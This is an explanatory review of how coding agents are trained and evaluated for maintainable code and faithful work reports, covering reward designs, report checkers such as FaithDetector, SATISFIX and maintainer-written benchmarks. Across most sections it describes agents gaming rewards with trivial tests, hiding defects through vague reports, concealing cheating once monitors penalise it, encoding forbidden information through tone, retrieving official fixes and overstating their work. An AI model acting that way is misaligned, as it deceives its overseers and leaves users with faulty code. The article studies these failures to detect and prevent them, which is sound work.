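Cursor used broader rewards to train Composer 2 on multi-step work in simulated versions of real sessions. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model earns extra reward for coding style and communication, and loses reward for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. An agent could avoid that penalty by finishing the items, but also by marking unfinished items as done or never writing a list.

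During training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only its terminal tool. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards to correct them when needed. It describes these rewards but doesn't give their weights or show what each one changed.

A further penalty discourages unnecessary effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the length of the model's reasoning, tool use and final message with the number of tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, but going from 99 to 102 adds only 0.3. This keeps the agent quick on easy tasks and lets it work longer on hard ones. An extra test run therefore adds the most to the penalty on a small job like the shop's discount, and a sentence disclosing a defect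 also adds a little. The penalty discourages both unless another reward outweighs these increases.

The Qwen Team trained directly on users' replies instead. A language model labelled senior software engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative in more than 125,000 recorded sessions with a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Each label applied to everything the agent had done since the user's previous message. Training pushed the model towards work that drew positive replies and away from work that drew negative ones, and had it imitate work that drew neutral replies as usual.

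This model solved 59.8 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1 percent on an internal benchmark, compared with 54.2 and 14.8 percent for a model that only imitated the same records. On tasks it failed, a judge model scored its communication 26.5 percent higher than the imitating model's. Training on user reactions can therefore make a coding agent more capable and perhaps clearer about its failures. But these engineers probably notice more than a typical user, and none of the benchmarks measured how hard the code was to change later.

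### Waiting for the outcome

Someone who rates work immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the model can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead collected feedback after a simulated outcome. A chatbot advised simulated customers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask which products had it. With ordinary feedback, the customer rated the conversation straight away. With the new method, the customer rated it after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television wasn't 8K.

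The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, participants rated them almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary training and 3.69 for training with simulated outcomes. After participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating was 2.65 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.71 for the one trained with simulated outcomes. The regret rate was 64 percent with the ordinary chatbot and 23 percent with the other.

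The simulation can be imperfect because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by encouraging false hopes. For code, a rater might see a simulated developer raise the member discount and then find that the invoices are wrong. Choosing which future to simulate is difficult, because Patch B would look fine if the shop's next change were a new payment method. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage situations need more adaptive simulations.

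*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses real outcomes, though only over short periods. It trains a code-completion model on what Tencent Cloud's developers wrote. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the developer finishes that passage and moves on, and takes the text in between as the correct answer. Another model trims this text to the length of a useful suggestion. Developers' acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent over five months as the method was improved.

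Like Cursor's Keep Rate, Echo picks up corrections that developers make without complaining. But Dong, Liang and colleagues warn that the final code can be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack. If a developer typed Patch B's invoice line and moved on, the model would learn to repeat the discount.

### Using the next task as a reward

A more direct way to reward maintainability would be to give one agent's code to a second agent along with a later request, and reward the first agent if the second succeeds. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain already make this kind of comparison, but to evaluate code rather than to train agents.

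If the later task takes as long as the original, one follow-on run per attempt doubles the cost of running agents. The signal would also be very noisy. Suppose the next agent succeeds 55 percent of the time on a clean patch and 50 percent on a messy one. That five-point gap is about the average in CodeThread. With one run each, the clean patch would do better 27.5 percent of the time, worse 22.5 percent, and tie otherwise. Reliably telling them apart would take roughly 800 runs on each. Training can average over many patches, so it doesn't need to settle every comparison, but the noise would slow learning.

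The second agent may also fail for reasons unrelated to the first agent's work. This is a credit-assignment problem, meaning it is hard to tell which earlier action caused a later result. In CodeThread, most of the failures the researchers examined on agent-written code seemed unrelated to the differences they had identified in that code. Designers could avoid penalizing the agent for a hard task by running the same follow-on task on the developers' code and rewarding only the difference in results, but that would take another run. Over days or weeks of real use, other people's edits would make it even harder to trace a result to one change. Dong, Liang and colleagues expect to face this problem if they extend Echo to longer work.

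An agent could game this reward by guessing the next request and building for it early, leaving the project with features nobody asked for. It might also write code that other agents handle well but people find hard to follow. Designers could reduce both risks by making later requests hard to predict and having people do some of the follow-on work.

### Approval that looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid using outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. MONA trains each step only on its own reward:

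reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of its later usefulness

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer considers worthwhile.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them, so its training score was high but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests by giving the test-writing step no reward from the code that followed. The model's training score was then lower, but its code did better on the thorough tests.

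MONA's overseer judges whether each step is likely to help later, before seeing any result. A user instead reacts to the finished work as it looks now, and ordinary training uses that reaction to reward or penalize every step that led to it. In the shop's case, an overseer who knows that prices change could reward the agent for putting the discount in one function, while the user may approve simply because the basket shows the right total.

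MONA is limited by the overseer's foresight, and it doesn't remove incentives that work within a single step, such as the incentive to flatter, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. Leaving a known defect out of a work report also takes only one message, so MONA would not stop an agent from learning to do it if the overseer couldn't see the defect.

Another of their experiments suggests a risk for follow-on rewards. A model summarised loan applications for a second, fixed model that decided whether to grant the loan. The summaries were not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, but when the first model's reward depended on the second model's decisions, it learned to convey nationality through tone. A coding agent rewarded for another agent's success could likewise learn to use comments or phrasing that help that particular model but are useless to people. Using several different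 models for the follow-on work would make this harder.

*RLHS* and *MONA* disagree about which danger is greater. *RLHS* uses outcomes because a model can mislead people about the future, while *MONA* avoids them because an agent can manipulate how people measure them. For ordinary code changes, the first danger seems more pressing. The agent writes the report that shapes the user's expectations, but it has little control over which prices the shop changes six months later. Farquhar and colleagues also intend MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for today's.

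### Reviewer models

Some developers already train multi-step agents with a reviewer that assesses more than test results. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe the method, called GAGAR, that Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2.6 models. The agent attempts each task 16 times. A reviewer agent then inspects the attempts together, runs checks where needed and ranks those that passed the tests. It scores them on five criteria:

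| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable overall approach | 30% |
| Precise implementation | 25% |
| No unnecessary changes | 20% |
| No unintended side effects | 15% |
| Consistency with the existing code | 10% |

Each passing patch gets a quality factor f of at most 1, and its training credit is

credit = (1 − share of attempts that passed) × f / average f of the passing patches

Suppose two of four attempts pass the tests. The reviewer gives Patch A a factor of 1 and Patch B a factor of 0.85, so their average is 0.925. Patch A's credit is 0.5 × 1/0.925 = 0.54 and Patch B's is 0.46, whereas tests alone would give both 0.5. The total credit stays the same. When the researchers instead reduced the credit of weaker patches without giving it to better ones, training became less stable, with much longer agent sessions and erratic results.

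On the DeepSWE benchmark, the agent trained with GAGAR solved 62.2 percent of tasks after 28 training steps, compared with 50.2 percent for one trained on tests alone. Claude Opus 5, which had not been the grader during training, then reviewed attempts at 30 tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The GAGAR agent's attempts averaged 4.03 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.70 for the tests-only agent's. Its passing patches also won about 70 percent of comparisons on average.

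Of these designs, this one comes closest to training a working agent for maintainable code, but the quality result has weaknesses. Opus 5 used the same five criteria as the reviewer in training, so it may share that reviewer's blind spots. The comparison was also made while the agent trained on tests alone was getting worse. Eight steps earlier, that agent had solved 58.5 percent of tasks. Nobody gave the patches to another developer or agent to extend.

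The weights could even favour Patch B. If a reviewer gave Patch B one more point than Patch A for avoiding unnecessary changes and one less for consistency, it would score 0.1 higher overall. Data from follow-on tasks could show whether such weights reflect how much work a patch creates later.

The Qwen Team found that reviewer rewards can make code worse. When a judge scored web pages from source code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that operated the page in a browser didn't cause this, because its score depended on what the page did. For larger programs, the team's reviewer agent sometimes read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading or excused failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs on 67.4 percent of tasks, up from 57.9 percent. Adding still more rules lowered this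 to 59.6 percent.

The team also used a reviewer to penalise agents for shortcuts, such as looking up the project's original fix, and added new patterns for it to detect as agents found new tricks. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, while the share solved without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. But these figures come from the same reviewer that penalised the agents, so they could miss shortcuts that agents had learned to disguise.

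Other projects give reviewers a rubric, a list of requirements written for the task. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) rewards an agent for how it works, using criteria such as editing the right function, avoiding repeated useless checks and staying within a reasonable number of steps. A similar rubric could require the agent to wait for a colleague's approval. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses rubrics to judge finished patches. It leaves training with rubrics to future work, citing reward hacking and credit assignment as problems to solve first.

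### Scoring the report separately

Most of these rewards concern the code or the way the agent worked on it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that an evaluator who gives a single score for the whole task might mark down an honest report because it draws attention to what is missing. Getting agents to do more of the work isn't enough to make their reports accurate. In the paper's experiments, agents required to use helper agents for a review covered more of the material, but 50.3 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete overstated their coverage.

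Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the work and the report separately, and checking each claim in the report against the session's records. They also suggest that evaluators test the scoring system by writing three reports on the same work, one accurate, one overstated and one full of needless doubts. The score for the work should be the same in all three cases, and only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting.

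The earlier example of a quick and a careful patch shows what such a score could do. Suppose the starting shares and training pressure are the same as before, a checker catches an undisclosed defect 60 percent of the time, and training subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever it does. The average penalty for an undisclosed defect is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

| What the agent delivers | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Share after training without penalty | Share after training with penalty |
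|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch, defect unmentioned | 0.90 | 0.60 | 67% | 9% |
| Careful patch | 0.80 | 0.80 | 24% | 67% |
| Quick patch, defect disclosed | 0.70 | 0.70 | 9% | 24% |

The careful patch now ranks first, and the mean value rises from −0.47 to +0.28 hours per task. An average penalty just above 0.10 would be enough to put the careful patch first. But unless the average penalty exceeded 0.20, an agent that had already written the quick patch would still do better by hiding the defect.

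The agent may also hide the defect from the checker by describing it vaguely. Suppose the checker then catches it only 10 percent of the time, and user approval drops by just 0.02. This option earns 0.90 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.83, more than the careful patch earns. If the model initially writes such reports 1 percent of the time, the same training raises their share to only about 3 percent, so the penalty seems to work. With training pressure 20 times as strong, their share rises above 90 percent.

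In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) derives this effect in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A penalty can restore honest work on tasks the agent expects to solve, but it can replace open cheating with hidden cheating on tasks the agent is less sure about. Hochberg cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever another model caught it cheating. With prolonged training, the penalised model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards of flagged training examples unchanged because of this risk.

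Larger penalties help only if the checker is accurate. In the example, a penalty above 0.8 makes the careful patch score highest again, provided the checker never flags honest reports. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of careful patches, the penalty has to exceed 1.6. If it wrongly flags 10 percent, no penalty is large enough, because the checker flags careful patches as often as cleverly hidden defects.

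Rewarding the agent for disclosing defects can also teach it to leave defects in the code and report them. This would happen with a bonus above 0.10, because the disclosed quick patch would then earn a higher reward than the careful one. Hochberg finds a similar danger in rewarding agents for reporting that a task can't be solved, because they may give up on tasks they could have completed. Random checks can catch false claims that a task is impossible, but they wouldn't help here because the defect is real. The bonus should go to every accurate report, including one that correctly says the careful patch has no known defects.

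Hochberg's other remedy is to remove the reward for cheating. In the example, the people who approve patches during training would learn about the defect whether or not the agent reported it. Both versions of the quick patch would then earn 0.70, and the careful patch would earn the most without the need for a penalty. The agent would gain nothing by hiding the defect, and a separate score for accuracy would give it a reason to disclose the defect. For this to work, someone has to find the defect without relying on the agent's report.

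## How can evaluators and teams check agent work before they trust it?

When an agent's report leaves out a defect, the session's records may still reveal it, because they contain the commands the agent ran and the output it received. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37 percent of the reports they sampled, and they built a tool called FaithDetector to compare reports with session records.

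### Comparing a report with the session's records

FaithDetector runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the records from before the agent wrote it, but nothing later, so it can't rely on a user's complaint to identify a false claim. The model picks out the claims that can be checked against the records and looks for evidence on each one, guided by the kinds of misreporting that Yang and colleagues had catalogued. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, explains why, and quotes the claim and the evidence.

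In one session, the report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the baseline, GPT-6 Astra with only the simple request described earlier, found no clear problem.

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, which people had already labelled. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06 percent, compared with 80.42 percent for the baseline. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the tool flags):

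F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score for unfaithful claims, 88.91 percent, and the matching score for faithful claims, 97.21 percent. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |
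| Faithful claims passed | 1,830 | 1,794 |

A hundred reports like these would contain about 576 claims, 118 of them unfaithful. FaithDetector would catch 103 of those, miss 15 and raise 10 false alarms, while the baseline would miss 48 and raise 19 false alarms. A reviewer using FaithDetector could start with the 113 flagged claims instead of reading all 576. A faulty report often contains several unfaithful claims, so 15 missed claims needn't mean that 15 faulty reports get through.

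Some false alarms occur because FaithDetector applies a stricter standard of evidence than the human annotators did. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's packages had created a file listing their exact versions. The annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before and the installation had succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent never looked for the file afterwards. A team might want that strictness before a release but find it excessive at other times.

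The test left out claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the records, so the accuracy figures don't cover them. The records also can't show whether an untested feature works. FaithDetector can flag "it works" as unsupported, but someone still has to run the software to find out. FaithDetector would also pass an accurate report on the shop's Patch B, however hard the code is to maintain.

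Reviewers can apply the same approach by hand to the claims that matter most. In one session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents report what they checked, under which conditions, and what remains unchecked. In this case, the agent would have reported that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had tried it in the real program.

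### Asking about choices before the agent writes code

Checking an agent's report happens after the work is done, while SATISFIX, a method by Wang and Zhang, is applied just before the agent writes code. It targets specification satisficing, in which an agent reasons its way to a choice that doesn't fully meet a requirement.

An evaluator sends the agent a message that appears to come from the maintainers who wrote the task and may revise it. In it, the evaluator asks the agent to list each requirement it concluded it could handle differently from what the task states, along with its choice and its reason. The evaluator doesn't ask whether the choice is a mistake, since an agent that has accepted a choice would probably answer no. But an agent asked to advise on the task's wording has a reason to mention the choice.

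The next message tells the agent that the request didn't really come from the maintainers and that the task stands as written. It asks for the alternatives to each choice and a plan for checking them, but no decision yet. The last message asks the agent to run the checks, decide, and finish the task.

In the data-conversion task described earlier, the agent had decided that overwriting good fields was "likely acceptable". Under SATISFIX, it reported that this choice "violates a strict reading" of the requirement. It then reread the task and applied new data only to the failed fields, and its code passed all 69 tests.

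Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three existing methods that have a model review its own output. Self-Refine asks for feedback and a revision over several rounds, DeCRIM checks the output against a list of requirements, and ProgCo has the model write a program to verify it. GPT-5.6-Luna attempted the 113 tasks of the DeepSWE benchmark four times with each method:

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
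|---|---|---|
| No review | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | 44.25% | $0.65 |
| ProgCo | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| SATISFIX | 50.22% | $0.90 |

Across three models, SATISFIX raised the share of DeepSWE tasks the agent solved by an average of 5.09 percentage points. The average gain was 7.06 points on the hard part of SWE-bench Pro, but that part has only 51 tasks, so that is three or four more tasks solved.

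The adviser role seems to matter. In single runs, removing it and asking the agent directly lowered the score from 49.6 to 43.4 percent, the same as without SATISFIX. The method can also lower scores. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more such choices, it solved 44.4 percent, compared with 54.2 percent without the method. Wang and Zhang suggest that the agent had already built its plan on those choices.

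The benchmarks score patches by running tests, so the results don't show whether SATISFIX makes code easier to maintain or agents' reports more accurate. Nobody has tested this use, but a team could keep the agent's list and give it to whoever reviews the patch, so that someone with the authority to accept a doubtful interpretation sees it.

### Self-review and independent review

The existing self-review methods gained at most two points over no review, which is within the variation between runs. Wang and Zhang also cite earlier research in which language models favoured their own output when reviewing it. In a separate single run, they asked the agent to check its plan for mistakes before writing code. The agent solved 44.2 percent of the tasks, one task more than with no review.

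A reviewer that didn't write the code has no earlier decision to defend, but it can still miss many unfaithful claims. When GPT-6 Astra served as the baseline for FaithDetector, it was mostly judging another company's agent, since most SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. It missed 40 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 13 percent when it was given FaithDetector's instructions.

A second reviewer helps more when it doesn't overlook the same things as the agent. Suppose the agent leaves 20 faults in its work and the reviewer generally misses 30 percent of faults. The reviewer will miss about 6 of the 20 if its misses are unrelated to the agent's, but all 20 if it has exactly the same blind spots. Opening a new session with the same model removes the earlier reasoning but probably not the model's tendencies. A different model may help more, and a reviewer that runs the software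 gets evidence the agent didn't have.

Neither experiment gave the same patches to both their author and an outside reviewer, so they don't measure how much better independent review is than self-review. The evidence for independent review is the poor results of self-review and METR's finding that human maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests.

### Scoring a patch by maintainers' standards

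Human maintainers can write down what they would reject when an evaluation has too many attempts for them to review each one. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, built this way. More than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task setting requirements for projects they look after.

The requirements cover whether the patch works, whether it breaks anything, whether it stays in scope, and whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Some requirements are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a patch that failed even one of them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

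A FrontierCode score can be lower than the merge rate, which is the share of patches a maintainer would accept. If five attempts at a task earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0, the average score is 48 percent, but the maintainer would accept three of the five patches, or 60 percent.

Programs handle the checks that can be written as code. One check requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original code, which exposes tests that would pass whatever the agent did. Another limits which files the patch may change and by how much. A language model grades qualities such as readability. Before a task is used, its author tries to pass it with a lazy or wrong solution, and also writes a valid alternative solution to see whether the grading is too rigid.

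One task resembles the shop's two patches. The agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

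Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks with 43 percent more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8, Grok 4.7 28.6 and Kimi K3 17.7. The same four models scored between 44.2 and 54.6 percent on version 1.1, so the stricter version separates them much more clearly.

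The same two models scored highest on a benchmark from outside Cognition, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026). Its 100 tasks have short requests (a median of 148 words) and large solutions (a median of 471 changed lines). It also has blockers for faults that a maintainer would reject. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs. Pigott chose tasks that current models found difficult, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle everyday requests.

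Counts of real merges can mislead evaluators, although they would take less effort to collect. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that acceptance of agents' fixes to slow code varied with the agent's record in the project and with whether the fix removed or added code. It detected no link between acceptance and the tests or speed measurements that came with the fix. An agent could therefore have a high merge rate because it works in projects that readily accept its fixes.

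Both benchmarks measure what maintainers expect to cause trouble. Nobody extends the accepted patches in either benchmark, so a high score is still a prediction about maintainability.

### Written rules and rules that tools enforce

An instruction file works only if the agent follows it. In the experiment on a required code comment, Claude Opus 5 followed the rule throughout the session 64 to 78 percent of the time. A short program could check the changed functions and reject any patch that lacked the comment, so the agent would have to add it before delivering the work.

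Lapses add up when a project has several rules. If an agent follows each of four rules in 75 percent of sessions, and the lapses are unrelated, it follows all four in 32 percent of sessions (0.75⁴). If tools reliably enforce three of the rules, that rises to 75 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because none of the experiments on instruction files compared a written rule with the same rule enforced by a tool.

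Limits on access are even firmer, because an agent without permission to merge can't merge before the review, regardless of its prompt or what its user asks for. Evaluators can limit access to answers in the same way. Cursor advises them to decide what an agent may search, fetch or recover while it runs, since it might otherwise find the official fix in the project's history. The agent also can't be allowed to change these settings, or it could turn the check off.

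Tools can enforce only rules that someone can write as a check. A program can confirm that the full test suite ran, but "keep this script minimal" needs judgement, and a line limit is a crude substitute. Enforcement also makes outdated rules more disruptive. An agent can ignore an obsolete test command in an instruction file, but a tool that requires the command blocks everyone until a person fixes it. Tools are therefore best suited to rules that have a clear answer and serious consequences when an agent breaks them, such as waiting for review. For the rest, a written rule and a reviewer may be enough.

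### An evaluation plan for one agent

Suppose the online shop's team wants to evaluate an agent before letting it work on the store's code. They take 20 sequences of five requests each from the project's history, 100 tasks in all. One sequence starts with the 10 percent member discount, adds gift cards and a new receipt, raises the discount to 15 percent, and ends with an invoice export.

Each task starts in a new session, from the code the agent left after the previous task. The team also runs each task from the developers' version of the code. The difference in results shows how much the agent's earlier work lowers its performance. In earlier experiments, this effect was substantial when old failures were left unrepaired.

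After every task, the team runs hidden tests for the new request and all earlier ones. It has to update tests that a new request makes obsolete, such as those that still expect the 10 percent discount. If the agent wrote Patch B and then updates only the basket when the discount rises, the new invoice test fails.

The team records whether the agent followed the rules by checking the commands it ran, the files it changed and the code host's records, without relying on the agent's report. The rules might be to run the full tests, stay in scope and wait for review before merging. An attempt to merge early counts as a breach even if it is blocked, because otherwise an agent that tried to break the rule would be recorded as following it.

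A detector then checks every claim in the 100 work reports, and a person reviews the flagged ones. That person also reads a random sample of the unflagged claims to estimate how many unfaithful claims the detector missed. If the error rates matched FaithDetector's, 50 unflagged claims would include one or two.

Here are invented results for two agents, and for the first agent after an update:

| Share of the 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent A, updated | Agent B |
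|---|---|---|---|
| New request works | 82% | 92% | 72% |
| All earlier tests still pass | 88% | 88% | 74% |
| No rule broken | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| No unfaithful claim in the report | 40% | 34% | 78% |
| Average | 75% | 76% | 75% |

Agents A and B tie on the average, but six in ten of Agent A's reports contain an unfaithful claim. A team that tests everything itself might still choose Agent A, but one that relies on the reports would be much safer with Agent B. The update raises Agent A's average even though its reports get worse, so anyone who follows only the average would miss the decline. Publishing the four scores separately avoids this.

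The team should also publish the margin of error for its scores. With 100 unrelated reports, a score of 40 percent has a margin of about 10 points either way. Tasks in the same sequence share code, so the real margin is probably wider. The team can estimate it by resampling whole sequences. The update's six-point drop could be due to chance, but the gap between 40 and 78 percent is too large to be.

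Outsiders need session records to judge whether evaluation scores are valid. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found agents that had obtained solutions or gamed the grader. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, now requires records for every passing attempt and gives a zero for reward hacking. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* separately reports how often agents would have passed FrontierCode 2.0 tasks but scored zero because they accessed solutions against the rules.

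*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should include checks for leaked answers and for unstated requirements that tests assume, as well as a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, after companies had cited its scores for 18 months.

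### Which checks would survive as training targets

The report check would quickly lose value if developers trained agents on its verdicts. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector, as in the earlier example of the vaguely described defect. An agent could also make so few definite claims that the detector has little to flag. Developers who train on a detector's verdicts should evaluate the agent with human labels or a detector not used in training.

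SATISFIX depends on the agent reporting its own doubtful choices. An agent that reports none skips the reconsideration and starts work. A reward that favours short sessions, like the effort penalty in Composer 2's training, could therefore teach the agent to report none. The message that claims to come from the maintainers might also stop working on a model that had seen it many times in training.

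In FrontierCode, the language model's grades for readability and style are the easiest to exploit, since an agent can learn which code the model scores highly. Hidden behavioural tests are harder to game, but if an agent were trained on the tasks, its score would be useless as evidence of how it performs on new ones. Cognition doesn't plan to release its tasks, and Pigott has published 24 tasks and held back 76.

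Giving the agent later tasks that build on its own code would probably be a more reliable check, as long as it can't predict the requests. It would then have to write code that can handle many possible changes, which is close to what the shop wants. Rerunning earlier tests is also useful because it rewards the agent for keeping existing behaviour working, though only the behaviour those tests cover.

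A permission that prevents an agent from merging early keeps working however developers train the agent, but a score for running the tests can stop working because the agent can learn to start the test suite and ignore the result.
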